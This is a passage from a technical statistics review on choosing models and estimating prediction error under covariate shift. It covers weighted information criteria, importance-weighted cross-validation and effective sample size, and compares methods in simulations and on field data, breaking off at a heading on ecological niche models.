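An assumption weaker than a full model gives a range for the error. If the slope of the true curve changes by at most M per unit of x, the curve at x = 2 lies within M/2 of its tangent at x = 1. But the analyst has to get M from another source, because data below x = 1 do not limit how sharply the curve bends above x = 1.

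### Comparison with a larger model

Suppose that a wide model contains the truth, including at the target inputs. Its prediction is then right on average, so the average gap between a smaller model's prediction and the wide model's prediction is the smaller model's bias. Squaring the observed gap overstates the squared bias, because the gap also contains noise. For nested least-squares models, the variance of the gap is σ² times the difference between the two leverages. Subtracting it, and then adding the smaller model's own variance, gives an unbiased estimate of its expected squared distance from the truth at x:

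(ŷ_small − ŷ_wide)² + σ²(2h_small − h_wide)

where h is the leverage of x in each model. The focused information criterion, which the previous section introduced, applies this idea to a single quantity, such as the mean outcome for one patient. The subspace information criterion, which Masashi Sugiyama and Hidemitsu Ogawa proposed in 2001, applies it to the whole fitted function. It measures the distance between functions with a norm, and that norm can be an average over the target inputs.

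Neither criterion needs overlap, because the wide model supplies the missing information about the function. But the estimate can be extremely noisy far from the data. Suppose the true function is a line, and the quadratic is used as the wide model to estimate the line's squared error at x = 2. The estimate averages 2.1σ², which is the correct value, but its standard deviation is about 76σ², and it is negative in two out of three data sets. With a cubic as the wide model, the standard deviation is about 2,290σ². A wider model is more likely to contain the truth, but it gives a noisier estimate of the bias.

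The reference can also be the same model fitted with importance weights. Apart from noise, target error is the average of f̂² − 2f̂f + f² over the target inputs, where f̂ is the fit and f is the true function. The last term is the same for every candidate. The weighted fit can replace f in the middle term, with a correction for the covariance between the two fits. Sugiyama and Müller (2005) proposed an estimator for covariate shift that, like this one, is unbiased if the model contains the true function and asymptotically unbiased otherwise.

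Kawakubo, Sugasawa and Kubokawa (2015), in *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation*, built a likelihood criterion using a comparison with a larger model. In small area estimation, a survey samples a few units in each of many districts, and statisticians predict the average of the unsampled units in each district. The sampled and unsampled units have different covariates, so the prediction involves a covariate shift.

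Most Akaike-type criteria assume that every candidate model contains the truth. This is false for many candidates, yet the criteria work well in practice. Kawakubo and colleagues explain that the log-likelihood in the criterion is itself a rough estimate of prediction error, so it already includes most of the error caused by a wrong model. Under covariate shift, however, the log-likelihood measures misfit at the training inputs, which may differ greatly from misfit at the target inputs. XAIC has this fault, which is why it kept the line at x = 2 in the previous section despite a clear bend.

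The criterion of Kawakubo and colleagues therefore drops the assumption and estimates the misfit at the target inputs. It allows for random differences between districts. If all outcomes are independent and there are n′ target inputs, its leading terms are

n′ log(2πσ̂²) + r[n′(1 + κ/n) + (sum of squared biases at the target inputs)/σ²]

Here σ̂² is the candidate's estimate of the noise variance, κ is the quantity from XAIC, and r is the true noise variance divided by the value that σ̂² approaches in large samples. If a candidate is too small, its misfit inflates σ̂², so r is below 1. For a candidate that contains the truth, r is 1 and the biases are zero. The criterion estimates r from the noise variances of the candidate and the full model, and the biases from the full model's coefficients. Smaller terms correct for the noise in these estimates. The remaining bias is of order 1/n, and a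 parametric bootstrap from the full model reduces it to order 1/n² for candidates that contain the truth. The method still assumes that the full model contains the truth, but it no longer assumes this of every candidate.

### Shimodaira's weighted criterion

Under weak extrapolation, overlap holds and the analyst can do without a correct wide model. The methods for this case use the importance weight

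w(x) = (density of target inputs at x) / (density of training inputs at x)

Averaging w(x) times a loss over the training distribution gives the average loss over the target distribution, because the training density cancels. This requires outcomes to depend on inputs in the same way in both distributions.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira used these weights for fitting and for model selection in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The fitted parameters θ̂ maximize a weighted log-likelihood, in which each training point counts w(xᵢ)^λ times. The power λ runs from 0, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, to 1, which uses the full weights. In large samples the full weights are best for a misspecified model and equal weights are best for a correct one. For moderate samples, the best choice is somewhere between, and a criterion selects it:

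IC_w = −2 Σᵢ w(xᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ̂) + 2 tr(A_w⁻¹B_w)

The first term is the fit to the training data, with each point weighted by its importance w for the target. The weight is w itself, whatever power λ of w was used to fit the model. If the model is wrong, its misfit near the target inputs therefore enters the criterion directly, through the training points there.

The second term is the penalty. The matrix A_w is the average over the training data of w^λ times the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, and B_w is the average of w^(1+λ) times the outer product of each point's gradient. The power in B_w is 1 + λ because a point's optimism is proportional both to its influence on the fit, which grows with w^λ, and to its weight in the evaluation, w. If all the weights are 1, A_w and B_w are the matrices A and B of Takeuchi's criterion, and IC_w is TIC.

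For a correct linear model with known noise variance, fitted without weights, the trace in Shimodaira's penalty approaches the κ of XAIC in large samples. His penalty is then 2κ, compared with k + κ for XAIC. The penalties differ because the weighted training error has its own optimism, which depends on the target inputs. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, restate Shimodaira's result that IC_w/2n estimates the expected target loss with a bias smaller than order 1/n. They add that the criterion does not work for complicated nonparametric models, which have no fixed list of parameters.

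Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, derived a Bayesian counterpart that needs no matrices. The penalty for each training point is w^(1+λ) times the variance of that point's log-likelihood over the posterior sample, a large set of plausible parameter values produced by a Bayesian analysis. One simulation run is enough to compute the criterion. It remains asymptotically unbiased for singular models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter values can give the same predictions. TIC and IC_w require inverting a curvature matrix, which is impossible for such models.

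### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, apply the same weights to cross-validation. The leave-one-out version multiplies each held-out loss by the point's weight before averaging:

(1/n) Σⱼ w(xⱼ) × loss(yⱼ, f̂₋ⱼ(xⱼ))

where f̂₋ⱼ is the fit without point j. The proof that this is almost unbiased has three steps.

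1. The fit f̂₋ⱼ does not depend on point j, so treat it as fixed. Let L(x) be its expected loss on a new outcome at x.
2. The average of w(xⱼ)L(xⱼ) over the training distribution is the integral of [p_target(x)/p_train(x)] L(x) p_train(x). The training density cancels, which leaves the integral of L(x)p_target(x), the expected loss of f̂₋ⱼ at the target inputs.
3. Average over the other n − 1 training points. Every term in the sum then equals the expected target error of a model fitted to n − 1 points, and so does their mean.

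The estimate is "almost" unbiased because each leave-one-out fit uses n − 1 points, while the final model uses n. With K folds, the fits use fewer points and the bias may be larger. The proof makes no assumption about the model, the fitting method or the loss, and it holds whether or not the fit used weights. It also covers the misclassification rate, for which Sugiyama and colleagues knew of no earlier method that worked under covariate shift.

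For least squares, the leave-one-out shortcut becomes the average of wⱼ[(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)/(1 − Hⱼⱼ)]². If the leverages are small, this is close to the weighted training error plus (2/n) Σ wⱼHⱼⱼ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)². The second term is Shimodaira's penalty for least squares, so the two methods should agree in large samples, as Stone showed TIC and ordinary cross-validation do.

The second step of the proof needs overlap, since the integral covers only inputs that can occur in training. If 30% of the target inputs fall outside the training range, the formula leaves out their error. Exact weights would then average about 0.7 instead of 1, which is a warning sign. But analysts who estimate the weights often scale them to average 1, which removes the warning.

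### The cost of weighting

Weighting removes bias but in effect uses fewer data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give an average as precise as the weighted one, assuming the spread of the loss does not depend on x. If the weights average 1, it equals n divided by the average of w².

Suppose that the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target inputs are normal with mean d and variance 1. Then w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2). The average of w² over the training distribution is exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²), so

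effective sample size = n·exp(−d²)

The next table uses 1,000 training cases. Its last two columns show why an analyst might accept the drawback. They give the large-sample squared bias, averaged over the target inputs, when the truth is a straight line plus c(x² − 1) and the model is a straight line.

| Shift d | Effective sample size | Training inputs above the target mean | Squared bias, unweighted line | Squared bias, fully weighted line |
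|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 2c² | 2c² |
| 1 | 368 | 159 | 7c² | 2c² |
| 2 | 18 | 23 | 34c² | 2c² |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 119c² | 2c² |

At d = 3, the weighted average is noisier than a single observation from the target distribution. In about a quarter of training sets, no input lies above the target mean, so the weighted estimate leaves out the upper half of the target distribution. Reaching an effective sample size of 100 would take about 810,000 cases.

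With several inputs, d is the overall distance between the two means. If ten independent inputs each shift by 0.63 standard deviations, d is 2, and 1,000 cases again have an effective sample size of 18. Modest shifts in each input can therefore greatly reduce the effective sample size.

This problem is hard to detect from a sample. The effective sample size, usually computed as (Σw)²/Σw², is never below 1, and it is too high when the sample lacks the largest weights. In the normal example, the average squared value of a weighted loss is exp(d²) times the average squared loss for inputs centered at 2d. At d = 2, the uncertainty of the estimate therefore depends mostly on losses near x = 4, but a training set of 1,000 has an input above 4 only about one time in 30. Most data sets miss these rare large contributions, so the weighted estimate is usually too low, although it is right on average.

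Unequal variances can be worse. Suppose both distributions have mean 0, and the training inputs have variance 1 and the target inputs variance τ². Then w² times the training density is proportional to exp[x²(1/2 − 1/τ²)]. When τ² is below 2, the average of w² is 1/(τ√(2 − τ²)), so 1,000 cases act like 866 at τ² = 1.5 and like about 140 at τ² = 1.99. When τ² is 2 or more, the exponent is never negative, and the average of w² is infinite. The weighted average then still approaches the right value as n grows, but more slowly than usual, and a single point can dominate it at any sample size.

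Shift makes it harder to rank models as well as to estimate their error. Suppose one model is exactly right and another is off by half a noise standard deviation everywhere, so their expected losses differ by 0.25σ². With 1,000 cases and no shift, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.03σ², and the right model almost always has the lower estimated loss. With a shift of d = 2, the standard error is about 0.24σ², roughly as large as the difference itself. The estimates for both models are unbiased, but choosing the model with the lower estimate is only moderately reliable.

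Sometimes the analyst can choose the training inputs. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues describe a chapter by Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira that uses the weighted-criterion framework to decide where to collect new data.

### Flattened weights

Raising the weights to a power λ below 1 makes them more even. In the normal example, fitting with w^λ gives, in large samples, the best fit for target inputs with mean λd instead of d. The effective sample size for the fit is n·exp(−λ²d²). At d = 2, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 368 with λ = 0.5, compared with 18 with full weights. The straight line's squared bias is 7c² with λ = 0.5, compared with 34c² without weights and 2c² with full weights. Square-root weights have a finite variance whenever overlap holds, because their squares are the original weights, which average 1.

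Flattening the weights stabilizes the fit but not the estimate of error, because Shimodaira's criterion and importance-weighted cross-validation both use the full weights for evaluation, whatever λ the fit used. Flattening the evaluation weights as well makes the estimate less noisy, but it then estimates the error for a population between the training and target ones. The choice of λ is also unreliable at d = 3, because the analyst picks the λ with the lowest estimated error and that estimate is nearly worthless.

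Another option is the relative weight,

p_target / [(1 − a) p_train + a p_target]

which can never exceed 1/a. With a = 0.1, no point counts more than ten times. Kimura and Hino (2023) show that flattened and relative weights belong to one family with two parameters, and they select both parameters with Shimodaira's criterion or with a weighted validation error. They also give bounds on the target error of the fitted model. The bounds tighten in proportion to n^(−1/2) if the weights are bounded, but only n^(−3/8) if they are not. Making the bound ten times tighter takes 100 times as much data in the bounded case and about 460 times as much in the unbounded case.

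### Where the weights come from

The theory treats the weights as known. Survey designers do know them, because they set the probability πᵢ that each person enters the sample, and they often sample small groups more heavily on purpose. Holbrook, Lumley and Gillen (2017), in *Estimating prediction error for complex samples*, combined these probabilities with Efron's optimism identity. For squared error and a population of N people, their estimator is

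(1/N) Σᵢ (1/πᵢ)[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

The estimator corrects each person's training error for optimism separately, then weights it by 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is that person's probability of selection. If the covariances are known and everyone has some chance of selection, the estimator is unbiased for the population error under any sampling design. For common regression models fitted by weighted likelihood, its penalty equals that of dAIC, an earlier version of AIC for surveys.

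The analyst usually has to estimate the weights from the training inputs and a sample of target inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* notes that estimating the training and target input densities separately and then dividing tends to perform poorly, because densities are hard to estimate. Where training inputs are rare, small errors in the denominator also become large errors in the ratio, and this is where the weights matter most.

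Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe methods that estimate the ratio directly. One method chooses weights that give the weighted training inputs the same mean as the target inputs. Matching a few such averages may not recover the true ratio, so kernel mean matching matches a very large set of them. Another method chooses the ratio that brings the weighted training density as close as possible to the target density in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In practice, it maximizes the average logarithm of the weights at the target inputs while keeping the average weight at the training inputs equal to 1.

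All these methods lose accuracy when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate data sets between them, estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios. Each ratio is then easier to estimate, but the effective sample size does not increase, because it depends on the true weights.

Estimated weights can also hide a lack of overlap. A normal curve fitted to the training inputs is positive everywhere, so it gives a finite weight even to inputs far beyond any that could occur in training. Those weights depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The analyst has then replaced an assumption about the outcomes with one about the inputs, and cannot check either one with the training data.

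## Simulations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true relation between input and outcome and can therefore compute the target error of every candidate model, which cannot be computed from training data alone under strong extrapolation. But this choice also affects the results. If the true relation is a straight line, a criterion that nearly always selects simple models does well even if its penalty is wrong.

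Simulations also differ in what they measure. Some compare the estimated error with the true error, which tests whether the estimate is the right size. Others count how often a criterion selects the best candidate, which tests how well it ranks them, or record the target error of the selected model, which is the error a user would get.

| Study | True relation | Target inputs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
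| Xu and Tibshirani | Linear or logistic, sometimes with squared terms that the model lacks | Means shifted by 2 or 3 training standard deviations | Size |
| Kawakubo and colleagues | The fifth of seven nested candidates | New draws from the training distribution | Size |
| Van Ommen, one input | x + 2, or the absolute value of x | Single points such as x = 0 and x = 4 | Selected model and its error |
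| Van Ommen, six inputs | Linear, with some coefficients close to zero | Same mean and covariance as in training | Error of the selected model |
| Rabinowicz and Rosset | The largest of three candidates | Times 15 and 20, after training on times 1 to 10 | Size, ranking and error of the selected model |
| Sugiyama and colleagues | A curve that no candidate matches | Shifted, with some overlap | Size and error of the selected fit |

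### How close the estimates come to the target error

Xu and Tibshirani compared cross-validation with their parametric bootstrap. Their least-squares design had 100 training cases with ten independent standard normal inputs. Four of the inputs had a coefficient of 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 5. The 1,000 target cases had inputs with a mean of 2 and a larger variance. The lasso designs had 10 or 50 inputs, and the logistic designs had 200 training cases and target inputs with a mean of 3.

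The next table shows how far the estimates were from the true error under covariate shift, as a percentage of the average target error. Bias is the average difference, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The table omits its sign. The typical miss is the average absolute difference. The bootstrap columns are for the version that starts from an estimate of in-sample error.

| Model | Bias, cross-validation | Bias, bootstrap | Typical miss, cross-validation | Typical miss, bootstrap |
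|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 10 inputs | 77 | 7 | 77 | 47 |
| Lasso, 10 inputs | 45 | 4 | 46 | 39 |
| Lasso, 50 inputs | 48 | 6 | 48 | 33 |
| Logistic, 10 inputs | 45 | 11 | 45 | 33 |
| Logistic, 50 inputs | 54 | 23 | 55 | 48 |

Cross-validation's bias is nearly equal to its typical miss, so it missed in the same direction almost every time. The bootstrap removed most of the bias, but its typical miss was still between 33% and 48%, partly because the true error depends on the training set. In the least-squares design, the shift moves all ten inputs the same way, so more than half of the error from estimating the coefficients comes from a single combination of the coefficients. That combination is estimated accurately from some training sets and poorly from others. The bootstrap estimates the average error over training sets, as Cp and cross-validation did in the transplant simulation.

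Xu and Tibshirani then added squared terms for some inputs to the true relation but not to the model. For least squares, the bootstrap still came closer to the target error than cross-validation did. For logistic regression, no estimate resembled the true error once the inputs also shifted. Xu and Tibshirani call this misspecification "an artificial and drastic one" and include it as a caution. It is drastic partly because the shift makes the missing terms matter far more at the targets. An input with mean 3 and variance 1 there has a square that averages 10, compared with 1 in training.

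Importance weights would not have helped in the logistic case. Each of the ten inputs shifts by three standard deviations, so the training and test means are 9.5 standard deviations apart overall, and the effective sample size is practically zero. The design is also not pure covariate shift, because subsampling the training cases to make the labels unbalanced by a factor of three changed how labels depend on inputs in the training set.

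Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated repeated measurements on 20, 100 or 200 subjects, with a noise variance of 15, 20 or 25, and ran each of the nine combinations 200 times. Each subject had a random starting level and a random slope, and the outcome also depended on time and six other variables. They compared tAI with two existing versions of AIC for correlated data. Conditional AIC is meant for predicting new outcomes from the same subjects, and marginal AIC for predicting outcomes from new subjects, but both assume that the new outcomes are measured at the training times.

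At times 15 and 20, both older estimates were too low, while tAI was centered on the average true error. Estimating the covariances instead of using their true values made tAI only slightly more variable. With 100 subjects and a noise variance of 20, the errors of the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.98). The true error varied more from run to run than tAI did, because predictions at late times magnify mistakes in the fit.

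The correction worked in simulations that satisfy its assumptions. The simulated time trend continues as a straight line up to time 20, and every candidate model includes that linear trend. A real growth curve might level off after time 10, and tAI would then be too low as well.

Kawakubo and colleagues simulated 10, 15 or 20 districts, each with three sampled and three unsampled units, and used seven nested candidate models, of which the fifth was the true one. One estimator corrected for the new inputs but assumed that every candidate contained the true model. It was almost exact for the fifth, sixth and seventh candidates. For the smaller ones, which omitted variables, it missed by up to 33%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

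With 10 districts, these errors changed the ranking. The scores are on AIC's scale, so lower is better. The candidate with three variables, which lacks two real ones, had a true score of 140.8, but its estimate averaged 114.7. That average put it ahead of the true model, which had a score of 116.5 and an estimate that was correct on average. With 15 or 20 districts, the average estimates put the true model first.

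All the inputs in this simulation came from one distribution. But with only 30 sampled and 30 unsampled units, the omitted variables can by chance have larger values in one group than in the other, and any such imbalance persisted because the authors used the same inputs in every run. Their criterion, which uses the full model to estimate the misfit at the target inputs, stayed within 2.3% of the true score for every candidate, and its bootstrap refinement stayed within 0.6%. The full model contained the truth by design, as the criterion requires.

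### Polynomials fitted to a line and to a corner

Van Ommen drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution and added noise with variance 0.1 to one of two functions, x + 2 or |x|. The candidates were polynomials, from a constant (model 1) to the sixth degree (model 7). The next table gives the average model number selected over 100 training sets. For XAIC, van Ommen tried two distributions of target inputs, the training distribution and one with four times its variance. AIC, XAIC and FAIC all included the small-sample correction.

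| Criterion | Truth x + 2 | Truth: absolute value of x |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.33 | 6.38 |
| XAIC, targets like training | 2.10 | 4.57 |
| XAIC, wider targets | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| FAIC at x = 0 | 2.94 | 6.56 |
| FAIC at x = 4 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| BIC | 2.02 | 5.70 |
| FIC at x = 0 | 2.66 | 5.29 |
| FIC at x = 4 | 3.12 | 5.35 |

When the truth is x + 2, the correct choice is model 2, the straight line. AIC usually selected it, but occasionally chose a higher-degree model, which produced very large errors in the tails. Averaged over the training distribution, FAIC's squared error was one-twentieth of AIC's, although FAIC did worse near x = 0, where it allows complex models. But any method that favors simple models does well with this truth. BIC selected model 2 almost every time without using the target inputs, and a rule that always picks model 2 would have done best.

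When the true function is |x|, no candidate model is correct. XAIC with the wider targets selected the quadratic in all 100 runs. At x = 4, FAIC selected a constant or a straight line in at least 73 runs. Van Ommen reports that FAIC had a low error compared with the other methods at all test inputs, and that XAIC with the wider targets did well far from the center but did worse than more complex models near the center.

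A method can have a low error compared with others and still be far off. In a large sample, the best-fitting constant and the best-fitting line both predict 0.8 at x = 4, where the true value is 4. The quadratic predicts 6.8. The sixth-degree polynomial comes closest, at 4.6, but the variance of its prediction averages at least 46 times the noise variance, and is usually well above that because few of the 100 training inputs lie beyond 2.5. The cautious criteria avoid this variance, but the models they choose are off by nine or ten standard deviations of the noise. XAIC and FAIC would not reveal errors this large, because both measure misfit only at the training inputs.

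### Six inputs and a mild shift

In van Ommen's second simulation, the candidate models were all 64 subsets of six inputs, and the true relation was linear. Two of the true coefficients were only 0.001 and 0.003 in size. With 60 cases and a noise variance of 0.1, leaving out the larger one adds about 0.00001 to the squared error, while estimating it adds about 0.0017. The best model for prediction is therefore smaller than the true one, which again favors caution.

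The target inputs followed a standard normal distribution. The training inputs followed the same distribution, a uniform distribution, or an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution. All three have the same mean and covariance, so in large samples κ equals the number of coefficients and XAIC's penalty is the same as AIC's. A shift correction therefore has little to correct in this design. The next table gives the selected model's squared error, excluding noise, averaged over 50 repeats and multiplied by 1,000.

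| Criterion | Normal, 60 cases | Uniform, 60 cases | Mixture, 60 cases | Normal, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| XAIC | 11.9 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| FAIC | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| BIC | 11.3 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| FIC | 19.6 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 11.1 |

XAIC did as well as AIC or slightly better in every setting. BIC did better than every corrected criterion in the first setting and better than XAIC in the mixture setting. FAIC was best in the mixture setting, where the density of training inputs varies most from place to place, but did worse than AIC in two of the other settings. Differences of a few percent over 50 repeats may be partly due to chance.

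The focused information criterion (FIC) did worst everywhere, with errors 50% to 59% above AIC's. Where training inputs are rare, the noise in the largest model's prediction looks like bias in the simple models, so FIC tends to select a complex one. In the polynomial simulation where the true function was x + 2, it selected more complex models at x = 4 than at x = 0. Van Ommen also saw FIC switch to an overly simple model where that model's prediction happened to coincide with the largest model's.

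Averaging the candidate models, with weights based on their scores, helped more than changing the criterion usually did. It lowered the error of AIC, XAIC, FAIC and BIC by 10% to 24%. After averaging, the errors of AIC and XAIC differed by about 4% at most.

A more recent comparison also has a design that favors cautious criteria. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria for choosing a formula to fit a data set. It hid each of seven true formulas among 100 altered ones, all of which fitted the training data better than the truth did. On average, minimum description length, which also penalizes the length of the formula, ranked the true formula fifth, BIC ranked it sixth, AIC ninth, and a bootstrap estimate of in-sample error 32nd. The test points came from the same intervals as the training points,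 so the results do not show how well the criteria work for extrapolation.

### When the largest candidate is the true one

The simulation by Rabinowicz and Rosset favors larger models instead. All three candidates contain time, plus two, four or all six of the other variables, and the largest is the true model. Across the nine settings, tAIC picked the candidate with the lowest true error at times 15 and 20 more often than conditional or marginal AIC did. Conditional AIC also did well with larger numbers of subjects. With 20 subjects, tAIC picked the best candidate less often when the covariances had to be estimated.

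A further simulation with 150 variables and 200 subjects shows that agreement can matter very little. The error in the last column is the average negative log-likelihood of a target outcome. Both columns use the true covariances.

| Criterion | Agreement with the best choice | Error of the selected model |
|---|---|---|
| tAIC | 96% | 2.43 |
| Conditional AIC | 88% | 2.44 |
| Marginal AIC | 2% | 2.45 |
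| Best choice | 100% | 2.43 |

Marginal AIC almost never made the best choice, yet it lost only 0.02. For normal outcomes, that is an increase in squared error of about 4% of the outcome's variance given the training data. Counting correct selections gives a near tie the same weight as a large loss, so the count is a poor measure of how much the wrong criterion worsens predictions.

The nine-setting design also makes choosing the wrong model less harmful than it might be elsewhere. Time is the only variable whose values shift, and every candidate contains it in the correct form. The candidates differ only in variables that have the same distribution at all times, so omitting one adds about as much error at the target times as in training. The ranking therefore never depends on how the trend continues, as it did for the line and the quadratic at x = 2.

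### Choosing the weights for a shifted target

Sugiyama and colleagues used a straight line as their only model and varied the weights in the fit. The true function is sinc, or sin(πx)/(πx), a wave that flattens as x moves away from zero. The 150 training inputs are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Typically only three or four training inputs lie above the target mean, and full importance weights reduce the effective sample size from 150 to about 10.

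The simulation used weights raised to a power λ between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, with λ selected by ten-fold cross-validation, with or without importance weighting. The table gives the average target error over 1,000 data sets. The last column excludes the 0.0625 due to noise alone.

| Method of selecting λ | Target error | Target error minus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest true error | 0.069 | 0.007 |
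| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 0.294 |

Ordinary cross-validation got the size of the target errors wrong and ranked the lines in the wrong order. The curve falls steeply over most of the training range, so the unweighted line slopes downwards and predicts about −0.48 at x = 2, where the true value is 0. In large samples, ordinary cross-validation estimates an error of about 0.10 for this line and about 0.67 for the fully weighted line, but their true target errors are about 0.35 and 0.06. The average error of 0.356 almost exactly matches the unweighted line's error, which suggests that ordinary cross-validation nearly always selected a λ at or near 0.

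Every candidate is a line with two coefficients, so a simple true function cannot explain this result, and a larger penalty could not have prevented it. Importance weighting achieved 97% of the possible improvement, but its error in excess of the noise was still about twice the lowest possible. Its target error also varied more between data sets than that of the best λ, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.011.

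Importance weighting helped less in the classification example by Sugiyama and colleagues. The task was to separate two classes with a straight boundary, using 500 training points in two clusters. The target clusters were shifted by two units in one input and four in the other. The average misclassification rate was 13.2% when ordinary cross-validation selected λ, 10.8% with importance weighting, and 9.0% for the best λ, so importance weighting achieved 57% of the possible improvement. The shift in the second input alone reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 2.

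The errors rose only slightly when both simulations were repeated with estimated densities in place of the true ones, using 100 target inputs for the regression and 500 for the classification. The densities were estimated by fitting a single normal distribution or by smoothing the observed inputs. The regression example had only one input, which was normally distributed, so estimating its density was much easier than estimating a density of unknown shape over many inputs.

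## Field data with held-out places, times and groups

In field data the true relation is unknown, but a researcher can leave out a region, period or group, fit the models to the rest, and compare their predictions with the outcomes left out. The target error observed this way is noisy because it comes from a single set of cases. Outcomes may also depend on inputs differently in the data left out. Most of the simulations ruled out such a change, and a correction that uses only the target inputs cannot allow for it.

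### Children's skulls and river soil

Rabinowicz and Rosset tested tAI, their estimator for correlated outcomes at new inputs, on the skull lengths of 27 children at ages 8, 10, 12 and 14. They fitted three models to ages 8 to 12 and predicted age 14. Each model gave every child its own starting level and growth rate. The average trend depended on age alone, on age and sex, or on age and sex with different growth rates for boys and girls. tAI was generally closest to the true error, which was the average negative log-likelihood of the measurements at age 14. Conditional and marginal AIC, which assume new measurements at the training ages, were too low.

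Rabinowicz and Rosset also held out each of the other ages in turn. The results for age 8 resembled those for 14, but at ages 10 and 12 tAI and conditional AIC did about equally well. This may be because of differences in leverage. For a straight line fitted to one child's other three measurements, the leverage is 2.33 at age 8 or 14 and 0.43 at age 10 or 12, while the average at the ages used in the fit is 0.67. The actual models pull each child's line towards the average line, which makes all these values smaller. The test extends only two years beyond the ages used in the fit, so it gives little information about longer forecasts, over which growth may slow.

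The second data set consists of 155 topsoil samples from the floodplain of the river Meuse, near the Dutch village of Stein. Rabinowicz and Rosset split the samples at random into training and test sets and fitted four Gaussian process regressions to the logarithm of the lead concentration. These regressions add a smooth random surface to an ordinary regression, so neighbouring places get similar predictions. The four models differed in how they used distance from the river, flood frequency and soil type. tAI was again closest to the error on the test samples, and both older estimates were too low.

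A random split does not shift the inputs, so the underestimate has another cause. Conditional AIC estimates the error for new samples taken at exactly the same spots as the training samples, where the model was already fitted to a lead measurement. A test sample may lie some distance from the nearest training sample. Ordinary cross-validation would have avoided most of this problem, because its held-out samples also come from new spots.

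Rabinowicz and Rosset then used all 155 samples to predict lead at 3,103 points on a finer grid of the same area. The older estimates were again lower than tAI, but the grid has no lead measurements to check either against.

### Crime rates in US states

Xu and Tibshirani used yearly violent crime rates for US states from 1977 to 2014, with 42 demographic variables as inputs. They divided the data in three ways, each time fitting a lasso regression to half of it and using cross-validation and their parametric bootstrap to estimate the error on the other half. The table gives the mean squared gap between the estimated and the actual test error over 200 splits. The bootstrap column shows the best of four versions.

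| Division into training and test data | Cross-validation | Best bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Single state-years at random | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| Whole states at random | 0.572 | 0.415 |
| Two clusters of similar states | 0.904 | 0.561 |

In the first row, nearly every state appears in both the training and test data, often in neighbouring years. Cross-validation is accurate there, but only for predicting a state whose other years are in the training data. The gap is about 100 times as large when whole states are held out. Xu and Tibshirani kept each state's rows in one fold, so cross-validation also predicted only unseen states. It was therefore estimating roughly the right quantity when the states were divided at random. It was probably inaccurate because each half has only about 25 states, and a few unusual ones can dominate the error.

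The bootstrap's advantage looks smaller if we take the square roots of the gaps, which puts them on the scale of the error itself. In the last row, the square root is 0.95 for cross-validation and ranges from 0.75 to 0.84 for the four versions of the bootstrap, so the best version reduces it by about a fifth. In the first row it is 0.08. Xu and Tibshirani suspect that crime depends on the demographic variables differently in different states. The bootstrap cannot detect this, because it generates the test outcomes from a model of the training states.

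They also trained on six western states, including California and Texas, and used each remaining state as a test set. In every test state, the bootstrap estimate was closer to the actual error than the cross-validation estimate was. All these results are about estimating the error of one type of model, so they do not show whether the bootstrap would also be better at ranking different models.

### Brain signals from another session

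Sugiyama and colleagues tested a choice between models on data from a brain-computer interface, a system that turns brain activity into commands for a device. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical signals, and a classifier decides which of two movements a person is preparing to make. The signals often change between recording sessions.

The 14 data sets came from five people, and each had 280 training trials. The first half of another session supplied unlabelled inputs for estimating the importance weights, and the second half supplied the test trials. The candidates were linear classifiers that differed only in λ, the power applied to the weights. The table gives the misclassification rate averaged over the 14 data sets.

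| Choice of λ | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 19.6% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 19.1% |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 18.9% |
| Best λ in hindsight | 18.2% |

Importance-weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation in three data sets and tied with it in 11. In those three, it lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or about one trial in a test set of 112. It achieved about 25% of the possible improvement over the ordinary kind, compared with 97% and 57% in the simulations. Even the best λ lowered the error rate by only 1.5 points compared with no weighting, so there was little to gain.

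Large shifts also make the weights unreliable. Sugiyama and colleagues measured the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test inputs, and the 14 values had a median of about 1.2. If the inputs are normal and only their mean changes, a divergence of D reduces the effective sample size from n to n·exp(−2D), so a divergence of 1 reduces 280 trials to an effective 38. Within each person's data, weighting tended to help more when the divergence was larger. But two of one person's sessions had divergences of 5.6 and 9.2, which would make the effective sample size far below 1 by this formula. Both kinds of cross-validation selected no weighting for those sessions.

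### Ecological niche models

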